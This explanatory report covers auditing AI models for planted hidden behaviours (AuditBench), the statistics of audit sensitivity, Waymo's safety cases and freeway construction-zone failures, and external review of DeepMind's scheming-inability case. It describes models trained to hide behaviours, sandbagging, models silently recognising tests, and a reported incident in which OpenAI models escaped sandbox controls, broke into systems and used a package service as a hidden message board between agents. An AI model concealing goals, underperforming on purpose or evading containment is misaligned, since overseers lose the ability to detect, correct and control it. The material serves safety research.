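Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models.

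The researchers told the auditor, an AI agent, that the model had a planted behaviour but not which one. The agent could write up to 25,000 tokens while investigating and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and they ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
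| Chat, plus having the model write as the user, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse at finding faults. The "honesty" changes often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. The agent also left some tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own text for the model to continue, it never tried the technique. A tool's measured sensitivity therefore depends on the auditor using it.

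How a fault was planted affected the agent's success about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their faults from documents. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned them from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

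All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so this experiment couldn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used 14 of these models along with unmodified ones, and let an AI auditor conclude that there was nothing to find. The paper reports that false positives complicated the audit. The most common false positive was a vague, benign-sounding goal that could fit almost any model.

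### How planting changes a fault

Planting can leave traces that make a fault too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 models before and after narrow extra training, using the first few words of unrelated text. The differences pointed to what each model had learned. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they translated into words such as "culinary". An AI agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than agents that could only chat with the model. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces.

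In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in models, including a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed a quirk about equally often, but interpretability tools usually found it much more easily in some versions than in others. The most realistic method, which added the quirk during the model's original training, often made it among the hardest to find. Quirks were generally even harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

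Planting a fault can also damage a model and make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The training had made their ordinary conversation worse and their reasoning look unnatural. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method. The results of the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

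A planted fault can be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and no standard adjustment will correct for the difference. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted fault reliably shows the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities and still produces natural-looking output and activations.

### What 18 out of 20 would show

Suppose the company plants 20 faults in copies of its coding agent, and an audit method finds 18. The best estimate of the method's sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Suppose also that a reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 20% before the audit, and that the method never flags a sound agent. A clean report then lowers that chance to about 2.4% if the sensitivity is 90%, 7.3% if it is at the low end of the interval, and 0.3% if it is at the high end.

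The interval covers only the luck of the draw among faults like these 20. Before applying it to a natural fault, the company needs reasons to believe several other things:

- The 20 faults are a fair sample of the kinds that matter. Twenty versions of one fault tell the company little about any other, and even AuditBench's 56 models have only 14 different behaviours.
- A natural fault would appear as often and as clearly, and the agent would hide it no better.
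- The planting neither left telltale traces nor damaged the agent.
- Nobody tuned the method on the same faults. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed its investigator agent on the hidden-objective game that it also used as a test.
- The real audit has the same access, time and skill. A result from a team with the training data doesn't apply to a team that can only send prompts.
- "Found" means the same thing in both. An auditor with ten guesses may include the right answer without knowing which guess it is.

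The company also has to run the method on sound agents, including some with odd but harmless habits, to measure the method's false-positive rate. Without that rate, the company can't calculate the likelihood ratio of a clean report.

### Whether clean reports add up

Suppose two tools each have 80% sensitivity, so each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 20%, and the second tool adds nothing. In between, where ρ is the correlation between their misses,

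share of faults that both miss = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

The next table again starts from a 20% chance of a fault and assumes no false alarms.

| How the misses overlap | Faults both tools miss | Chance of a fault after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 1.0% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 8.8% | 2.2% |
| Identical | 20% | 4.8% |

The difference between independent and identical misses grows with the number of tools. If ten tools each miss one fault in five, all ten would miss only about one fault in ten million if their misses were independent, but still one in five if their misses were identical.

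A company can measure how much two debugging tools' misses overlap by running both tools on the same planted faults and counting the faults that both miss. Twenty faults are too few, because two tools whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 would still have a 16% chance of sharing none, and the company might then wrongly treat the tools as independent.

AuditBench illustrates how misses can overlap. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64 runs and its concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64. With Petri's transcripts, it identified them in 41 and 37 runs. Each set of tools therefore missed about 40% of the time across the two behaviours. If misses didn't depend on the behaviour, two runs would both miss 16% of the time. But most of chat's misses concern deference, so two runs with chat alone would both miss 27% of the time, assuming that runs on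 the same behaviour are independent. Under the same assumption, a run with chat alone and a run with Petri would both miss about 15% of the time. Two runs with Petri would do about as well, because Petri's misses are spread more evenly across the two behaviours.

### When another test adds no distinction

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains mathematically when another test can help. Every evaluator, whether a person, a probe or a program, fails to distinguish some situations from others. It therefore sorts all possible situations into groups that look the same to it, called its partition. Several evaluators together fail to distinguish two situations only if every one of them puts both in the same group. Mahran proves that a further evaluator adds a distinction only if it separates at least one pair of situations that all the others group together.

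A coding agent might finish a task having deleted nothing, a file in the project folder, or a backup elsewhere on the disk. The company's file comparison covers only the project folder, so it can't distinguish deleting the backup from deleting nothing. A clean report from another supplier's program that checks the same folder adds no evidence about the backup. A counter that records how many files disappear from the whole disk does distinguish those two outcomes. The counter doesn't show whether a deleted file was a project file or a backup, but the file comparison does, so using both distinguishes all three outcomes.

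The theory also helps explain the sandbagging game. Mahran proves that if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no test of its behaviour can tell them apart. Cedar's imitation was imperfect but good enough to defeat the transcript readers and the prompts, both of which relied on its outputs. The probes, which used its activations instead, detected a difference. Further training helped because it changed the model rather than only observing it.

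A probe also can't distinguish two internal states if it gives them the same score. A model may control one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, but be unable to affect the others. Mahran shows that if the evaluator checks all the sources against one another, such a model can use the source it controls to hide only the differences that all the others miss. A disk log that the coding agent can't edit is therefore more useful than asking the agent to explain itself again.

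Mahran's result concerns whether a tool can distinguish two situations at all, not how likely an auditor is to notice the difference. An AI auditor that misses a deletion in one run may detect it in the next, so repeating a test can reduce chance misses. Repetition doesn't help if the deletion leaves no trace in anything the auditor sees.

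## Self-driving cars: safety cases checked against road experience

Testing a tool on planted faults shows only how well it finds the faults somebody thought to plant. Experience after release can reveal others, and self-driving cars have a great deal of it. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses a safety case to decide whether new software is ready for the road, and publishes how often its cars crash. By mid-2026, its cars had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers, but that year they repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction.

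### The operating domain and its hazards

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer claims its car can drive safely, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. It sets the limits of the safety case, while the operational profile specifies how often each condition occurs within those limits. When the domain changes, the developer needs new evidence. Waymo wanted to serve a larger part of California and use a new vehicle, the Ojai. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved both, but Waymo still needed an updated passenger safety plan, which the California Public Utilities Commission approved in August 2026.

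Engineers then analyse the hazards within the domain. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates the total risk by adding up all the scenarios a car may meet:

risk = Σ (exposure × crash probability × consequence)

Suppose a car encounters a closed freeway lane once every 10,000 miles, wrongly enters one in 1,000 of those lanes, and injures someone in one of every 50 entries. This hazard then causes one injury crash per 500 million miles. If the car actually enters one closed lane in 20, the rate is one injury crash per 10 million miles. The estimated total injury crash rate leaves out any hazard missing from the list, however dangerous.

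These estimates also depend on who makes them. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that safety engineers differ in experience and in how well they know the system. It argues that regulators cannot justify approving a car without a safety case that sets out the reasoning.

### Failures without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the standard that sets the rules for qualifying car makers' tools, covers malfunctions such as a sensor that stops working. But a car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. For example, the camera may work perfectly while the model that interprets its images has never learned to recognize a row of cones across a lane at night.

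ISO 21448 covers failures of this kind. Engineers who follow it classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether the car handles them safely. They address known dangerous scenarios by changing the car or restricting the conditions it drives in, and they look for unknown ones through varied tests and road driving.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why older safety rules don't suit machine learning. Those rules assign each safety function an integrity level and prescribe development measures for that level. At the strictest level, the function should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Models for common classification tasks are wrong between one time in 10 and one time in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures.

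Adler and Klaes therefore want developers to argue that the measures they chose are sufficient for the particular system, and to state their assumptions. For example, if a robot uses an infrared camera to detect workers, the safety case depends on the assumption that body heat is detectable through their clothes. The factory may then need a rule about what workers wear.

UL 4600 applies this approach to self-driving cars. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, describe it as a safety-case standard for autonomous products. The developer writes the argument, addresses a long list of possible hazards and omissions, and monitors whether the claims still hold after release. The standard doesn't set a passing score or a fixed list of tests.

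The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) produces the part of a safety case that concerns one learned component. For a model that detects closed lanes, its six stages might look like this:

1. Scope: identify which of the car's safety requirements depend on the detector.
2. Requirements: turn them into something measurable, such as detecting 99.9% of closures from 150 metres away, including at night.
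3. Data: show that the training and test images cover the relevant roads, weather and cone layouts.
4. Learning: justify the choice of model and how the team trained it.
5. Verification: test the model on images that the team did not use to develop it.
6. Deployment: show that the detector still meets its requirements inside the car, and monitor the assumptions behind them.

If nobody collects images of cones at a freeway ramp, both the training set and the test set will probably lack them. The detector could then pass the fifth stage and still fail at the ramp.

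### The structure of Waymo's case

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that its driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. United Nations and European Union rules also define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, with human driving as the baseline. But *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that these rules leave it unclear how developers should address anything beyond overall accident statistics.

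Waymo divides possible hazards among three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. Each layer has acceptance criteria that every new combination of software and hardware must meet before release. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) says the criteria cover things such as avoiding incidents, completing journeys and obeying driving rules. Waymo also assesses whether the set of criteria is complete and whether the argument and evidence are credible.

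*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the company's three basic types of test: simulation, closed-course driving and driving on public roads. On a closed course, engineers can stage dangerous encounters with a real car, but only ones they have thought of. Public roads have the real mix of traffic, but the worst events are rare. Simulation can repeat those events thousands of times, provided the simulated cars and people behave realistically.

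Waymo also uses simulation to test its software against a stricter standard than the average driver. Its engineers compare the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modeled driver who is sober, rested and already looking at the danger. In another study, they reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with the software. It avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

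That study supports a claim about crashes human drivers cause, many of which involve speeding, alcohol or distraction. It provides little evidence about mistakes people rarely make, such as steering between cones into a closed lane.

Process audits support the claims about operations. When a car's software can't interpret its surroundings with confidence, it can request information from a remote employee. Waymo reports that an independent auditor found this remote assistance consistent with industry best practices. The audit is evidence that the company has sound procedures, but it can't establish that the software requests help whenever it should.

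### Where the debugging tools fit

Engineers debug a self-driving car partly by replaying incidents. A car records what its sensors detected and what its software did, so engineers can run new software on the same events. Waymo has also used replay to estimate how often its cars would have crashed if test drivers had not taken over.

Perception-error analysis compares the objects the software detected with those that were there. It is easiest in a modular system, where separate components detect objects, locate the car, plan a route and control the steering. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) notes that engineers can trace an error to its source more easily in such a system, although errors can build up from one component to the next. An end-to-end system, which turns sensor data directly into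 driving commands, avoids some of this build-up but is harder to explain.

Suppose a car drives into a lane closed off with cones. If the detection component missed the cones, the team may need more training images. If it detected them but the planning component assigned a higher risk to a truck behind the car, more images won't help. An end-to-end system may keep no separate record of what it detected, so engineers have to use explanations such as saliency maps, or remove the cones from a simulated scene and see whether the car drives differently.

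Explanations of driving decisions need particular care in a safety case. According to Omeiza and Kunze, researchers have mostly evaluated them with user studies, which measure things like trust and plausibility, not whether an explanation accurately reflects how the system made its decision. In one of Omeiza's studies, only people who were told why the car had not done something else made more positive comments about trusting self-driving cars. This finding is useful for designing a passenger display, but a convincing explanation could also make people trust an unsafe car.

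| Tool | How engineers use it | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Incident replay | To find a cause and test a repair | The new software handles these recorded events |
| Perception-error analysis | To decide which data or component to improve | The miss rate is below a limit, if the sample is representative and someone has checked the labels |
| Explanations of decisions | To choose which experiment to run | A particular object caused a decision, if removing it changes the decision |

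Reviews of real crashes can also reveal causes other than the AI. Understanding AI examined 45 of the most serious crashes involving Waymo's cars in a period ending in mid-2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which better driving software could not have prevented.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* bound, the distance without a death is

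3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died along the way, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

The test is also hard to pass. Cars as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance would be 22% for cars twice as safe and 74% for cars ten times as safe.

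### What 271 million miles support

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo mainly compares injury crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones. Its cars were in about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. With this many crashes, chance alone is unlikely to move the reduction outside about 79% to 85%.

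| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts crashes per mile driven by its own cars, so a fair comparison with human drivers has to use crashes per mile driven by each driver. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo also matches the human figures to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

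Because people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy an airbag, where the reduction is 82%.

An independent study reached similar conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers,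 but the sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying study, also found that driverless cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars, over this period and on these streets, were in fewer injury crashes than human drivers as a group. That group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the results don't show how the cars compare with careful drivers.

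The claim also covers many versions of the software together. Driving 10 million miles without a serious crash would be only weak evidence that a new version is safer than human drivers. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a version only as safe as human drivers would average about two in that distance and have a 12% chance of having none. Waymo could analyze each version separately, but it would then have fewer miles of data for each.

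Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving, so even a record with no deaths would leave considerable uncertainty. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven too few miles, so it could not support a claim that they were safe there.

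### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars first had trouble with freeway construction zones in spring 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes the early incidents and the repair. The table covers later events, up to November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass signs for closed ramps and enter construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes. |
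| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. |
| June 16 to 29 | The cars receive new software. Freeway driving begins to resume on June 25. |
| July 29 | Freeway rides for the public start again in Phoenix. |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a closed section of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. |
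| November 6 | A car tries to get around police vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco. |
| November 11 | The California DMV bans Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. |

Waymo said that in the May incidents its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or done both. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones.

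In November, fourteen weeks after public rides resumed, Waymo cars again entered a closed section of freeway. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson noting that this followed restrictions and corrective actions for similar incidents in May. The cars may have failed for a different reason this time, but Waymo's earlier evidence had not been enough to show that they could handle this whole class of situation.

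The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Crash statistics would therefore not have included these incidents, even if the statistics had covered freeways.

A dangerous type of situation can also cause crashes without changing the average much. In the earlier example, a car that entered one closed lane in 20 would have one extra injury crash per 10 million miles. That would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, and the reduction relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to 80%. Construction workers would face much of the added danger, even though most of the benefits would go to other people on the road.

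The incident rate also depends on which encounters are counted. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo's cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At 10,000 encounters a day, the 13 incidents in April and May came to about one in 29,000 encounters over 38 days. But if 1% of those encounters were on freeways, the freeway rate was about one in 290.

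Waymo's cars also had trouble with floods. SFist (2026) reports that in May Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, about two weeks after a recall over the flooding problem. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall as the fleet's sixth.

After the November ban, Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. If the DMV allowed at most one wrongful entry per 10,000 freeway closures, Waymo would need about 30,000 independent encounters with closures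 without a failure, and miles on city streets would not count towards that total.

### Indicators that reopen a safety case

UL 4600 uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The developer sets a limit in advance. If the measurement exceeds that limit, the claim has a defeater, and the developer has to investigate even if nobody has been hurt.

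The indicator for the claim that a car stays out of closed lanes could be the number of wrongful entries per 10,000 closures. This gives a much earlier warning than counting injured workers. Other indicators can test the safety case's assumptions. If the case assumes that closures appear on the car's map before work begins, the company could count how often its cars find an unmapped closure.

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo committed to monitoring whether its cars on the road meet the metrics on which it based their approval. In April and May 2026, an internal committee reviewed the incidents within a day or two of the latest ones and restricted freeway driving. The monitoring worked in that Waymo stopped the activity before anyone was hurt, but deciding when to resume it was harder.

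Waymo restarted after changing its software and operations. Under an indicator-based approach, closing the defeater would require both a repair and new evidence for the original claim. Waymo would need to gather that evidence from a varied set of closures that it had not used to design the repair. It could then return to freeways in stages, with a limit on wrongful entries at each stage.

Outsiders have a harder time monitoring the cars. US companies have to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, but not how many miles the vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. Its researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge which of 736 crashes a person would have reported to the police, and they kept only 22%. IIHS concluded that the current system isn't good enough to continuously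 monitor a large expansion.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

The company with the coding agent can adopt much of this approach. It can specify which tasks and permissions its safety case covers, and require new evidence before adding a new task or permission. It can also report failures separately for each kind of task, so that good results on thousands of routine edits don't hide poor performance on Windows junctions.

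Indicators would work for the agent too. Its claimed limit of one unauthorised change in 100,000 tasks allows for about two in the first 200,000. If customers report six, the company should reopen the case, because an agent exactly at the limit would have less than a 2% chance of making six or more. The company could also count attempts that a guard blocked, just as Waymo can count wrongful entries that didn't lead to a crash.

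The operating domain is much harder to transfer to general-purpose models. Engineers can keep a car within a mapped area, but these models accept almost any request in words, and a harmful request may look like a harmless one. Adler and Klaes warn that engineers can't foresee every relevant situation when they don't know or restrict where a system will operate. The problem is worse for a chatbot that people use for medical advice, programming and homework.

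Waymo could also compare its cars with human drivers because the police had recorded crashes for decades and governments had estimated how far people drive. Nobody has comparable records of how often human programmers delete a customer's data without permission, either in total or per task. The coding company can still set an absolute limit, but it would have trouble showing that its agent is safer than the programmers it replaces.

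Crashes are also hard to miss. A damaged car usually leads to a report, whereas a subtle error in code an agent wrote may go unnoticed for months, and the agent might conceal it. Attackers can also search for a request that defeats a model's safeguards and share it, so the failure rate may rise suddenly even though the model hasn't changed.

Road experience can correct a car's safety case because most failures are small enough to learn from. Before the recall, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times without hitting anyone. A developer whose safety case concerns an event that could kill 1,000 people can't wait for one to happen to test its claim. It needs indicators of earlier steps, such as attempts to get past a safeguard, and evidence that those steps would show up before the harm occurs.

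## Outside reviews of safety cases for AI models

When a safety case concerns a disaster that has never happened, there is no accident record to check it against, so reviewers have to examine the argument and the evidence. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for one of its models, and a team of outsiders then spent three months looking for reasons to reject it.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

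A model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. A developer who can show that a model lacks this ability doesn't have to prove that the model's goals are good, which is much harder.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two branches:

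1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in. DeepMind supported this with published research and its own analysis of possible threats.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind supported this with behavioural tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for what a scheming model would have to do in reality.

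If *H* is the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, *S* is stealth and *A* is awareness, the argument is

*H* ⇒ (*S* and *A*)

not *S*, or not *A*

therefore not *H*

The logic is valid, and the second branch has some redundancy because the conclusion holds even if the model has one of the two abilities. That redundancy is lost if one problem would invalidate both sets of tests, such as the model deliberately doing badly on all of them. The same is true of two debugging tools that miss the same faults.

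### What the reviewers could not pin down

Six reviewers each worked on the case for about one day a week, for a total of four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

The reviewers began with the scope of the case. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether the "model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

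These gaps affect what reviewers can conclude from the test results. A model that fails a stealth test when it has no memory between sessions might pass if it has a long record of how its overseers behave. If nobody has specified which setup the company will use, a reviewer can't tell whether the company tested the right one.

Barrett and colleagues also want a safety case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid, much as a safety performance indicator does for a self-driving car. According to DeepMind's published description of the model, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test do too. Barrett and colleagues object that developers are actively trying to increase situational awareness because it makes a product more useful.

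### Three questions about each set of tests

The reviewers asked three questions about the stealth tests and the awareness tests:

- Proxy validity: do the tasks measure the ability in question?
- Performance: do the results robustly show that the model did badly on those tasks?
- Transfer: how far do the results support a claim that the model would lack the ability in deployment?

They then rated the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

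| Ability | Claim with moderate support | Claim with weak support |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | The model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | The model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment |
| Situational awareness | The model does not reliably use knowledge of its situation to lift constraints in these tests | The model lacks the basic awareness that would matter in deployment |

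The same test results can support one claim much better than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without dangerous stealth would do badly on the tests 95% of the time, while a model that could reliably do the tasks would do badly only 10% of the time. A bad result then favours the narrow claim, that the model can't reliably do the tasks, by a likelihood ratio of 9.5. But a model with enough stealth to cause harm in deployment might still do badly 60% of the time, because the tasks were unlike its work, it lacked the right tools or it held back. The ratio for the broad claim, that the model lacks the stealth to cause harm in deployment, is therefore only about 1.6. A reviewer who started at 50% on each claim would end at about 90% for the narrow one and 61% for the broad one.

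Barrett and colleagues left such figures out of their main text because they judged the probabilities too subjective and because the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. The two reviewers who did this work found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

### Accidents that needed no stealth

The reviewers also criticized the first branch. No test of Gemini could have supported it, because it depended on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reasoning was that if ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth to cause such harm.

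DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked example in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing the model with human employees. They also found two historical counter-examples:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
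- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

In both incidents, someone had access to a powerful system, and the usual checks failed to stop a bad change even though nobody had to hide anything. A model with the same access might need to get only one harmful change accepted.

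The CrowdStrike outage is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how often overseers would catch deliberate sabotage. But one case is enough to refute the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

If stealth is unnecessary, the case loses its redundancy and depends entirely on the claim that the model lacks situational awareness. The reviewers considered the tests for situational awareness narrow. They also found that the cited research supported treating awareness as a matter of degree that is relevant to safety, but did not show that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm.

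A model might contribute to harm without scheming. Staff could come to rely on it so heavily that they stop checking its work, and a later model could exploit the resulting weaknesses. The reviewers call such a route a precursor pathway. The first model could pass every test for scheming, because the damage comes from gradual changes in how people use it.

### Counter-cases and praise

A counter-case is an argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the original safety case is inadequate. The reviewers wrote three.

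One criticized the use of the tests, arguing that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini wasn't sandbagging and that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. Another criticized the reliance on human oversight because AI systems can produce more work than people can review, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and reviewers get tired of alerts or trust the AI too much.

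The last argued that product tests alone are never enough for a high-stakes deployment. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also want evidence about how the company works, such as how it manages changes and responds to problems.

Barrett and colleagues also praised DeepMind for a clear top-level claim, thoughtful tests and the decision to publish those tests. They found the case more open about its structure and some of its own defeaters than most public justifications for releasing a model. Because DeepMind had written down the steps of its argument, the reviewers could criticize them individually. They attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field.

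The reviewers' verdict has limits too. They judged the case as if it supported a deployment decision, which DeepMind may not have intended, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. Some of the engineering documents they said were missing may exist inside Google. They also used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Bloomfield, had developed with Rushby. They objected to the case's use of an either-or argument, which breaks the rules of the notation they applied but can still be logically valid. Their CrowdStrike counter-example and their doubts about transfer don't depend on those rules.

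### Reviews with more access

Barrett and colleagues consider METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports the closest work to their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report in October 2025 and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues note that their own review, unlike METR's, involved little contact with the developer. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing documents and spent their time on a better version.

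Anthropic's own audit of Opus 4.6 found signs that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested without saying so. That finding is a defeater for behavioural evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether the model has a hidden plan for sabotage.

Outsiders have also investigated a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each published an independent report on the incident.

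The models unexpectedly wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, and used those files as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They also reached the internet through the service. A safety case that claimed isolation would have needed evidence about this service as well as the agents' sandboxes.

An investigation like this is easier than reviewing a safety case, because the investigators know that something went wrong and can look for records of how it happened. A reviewer of a safety case has to judge whether the developer has overlooked a way that something could go wrong but hasn't yet.

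### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Two months after that incident, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases that apply before a model is finished. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the evidence the guidelines call for in three areas.

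For alignment, OpenAI wants automated and human checks of the training data and better graders to score the model. AI agents look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and researchers track whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them. For containment, attackers repeatedly test the sandbox and its surrounding infrastructure, and the company keeps records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. For monitoring, the system must have high recall (sensitivity) for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

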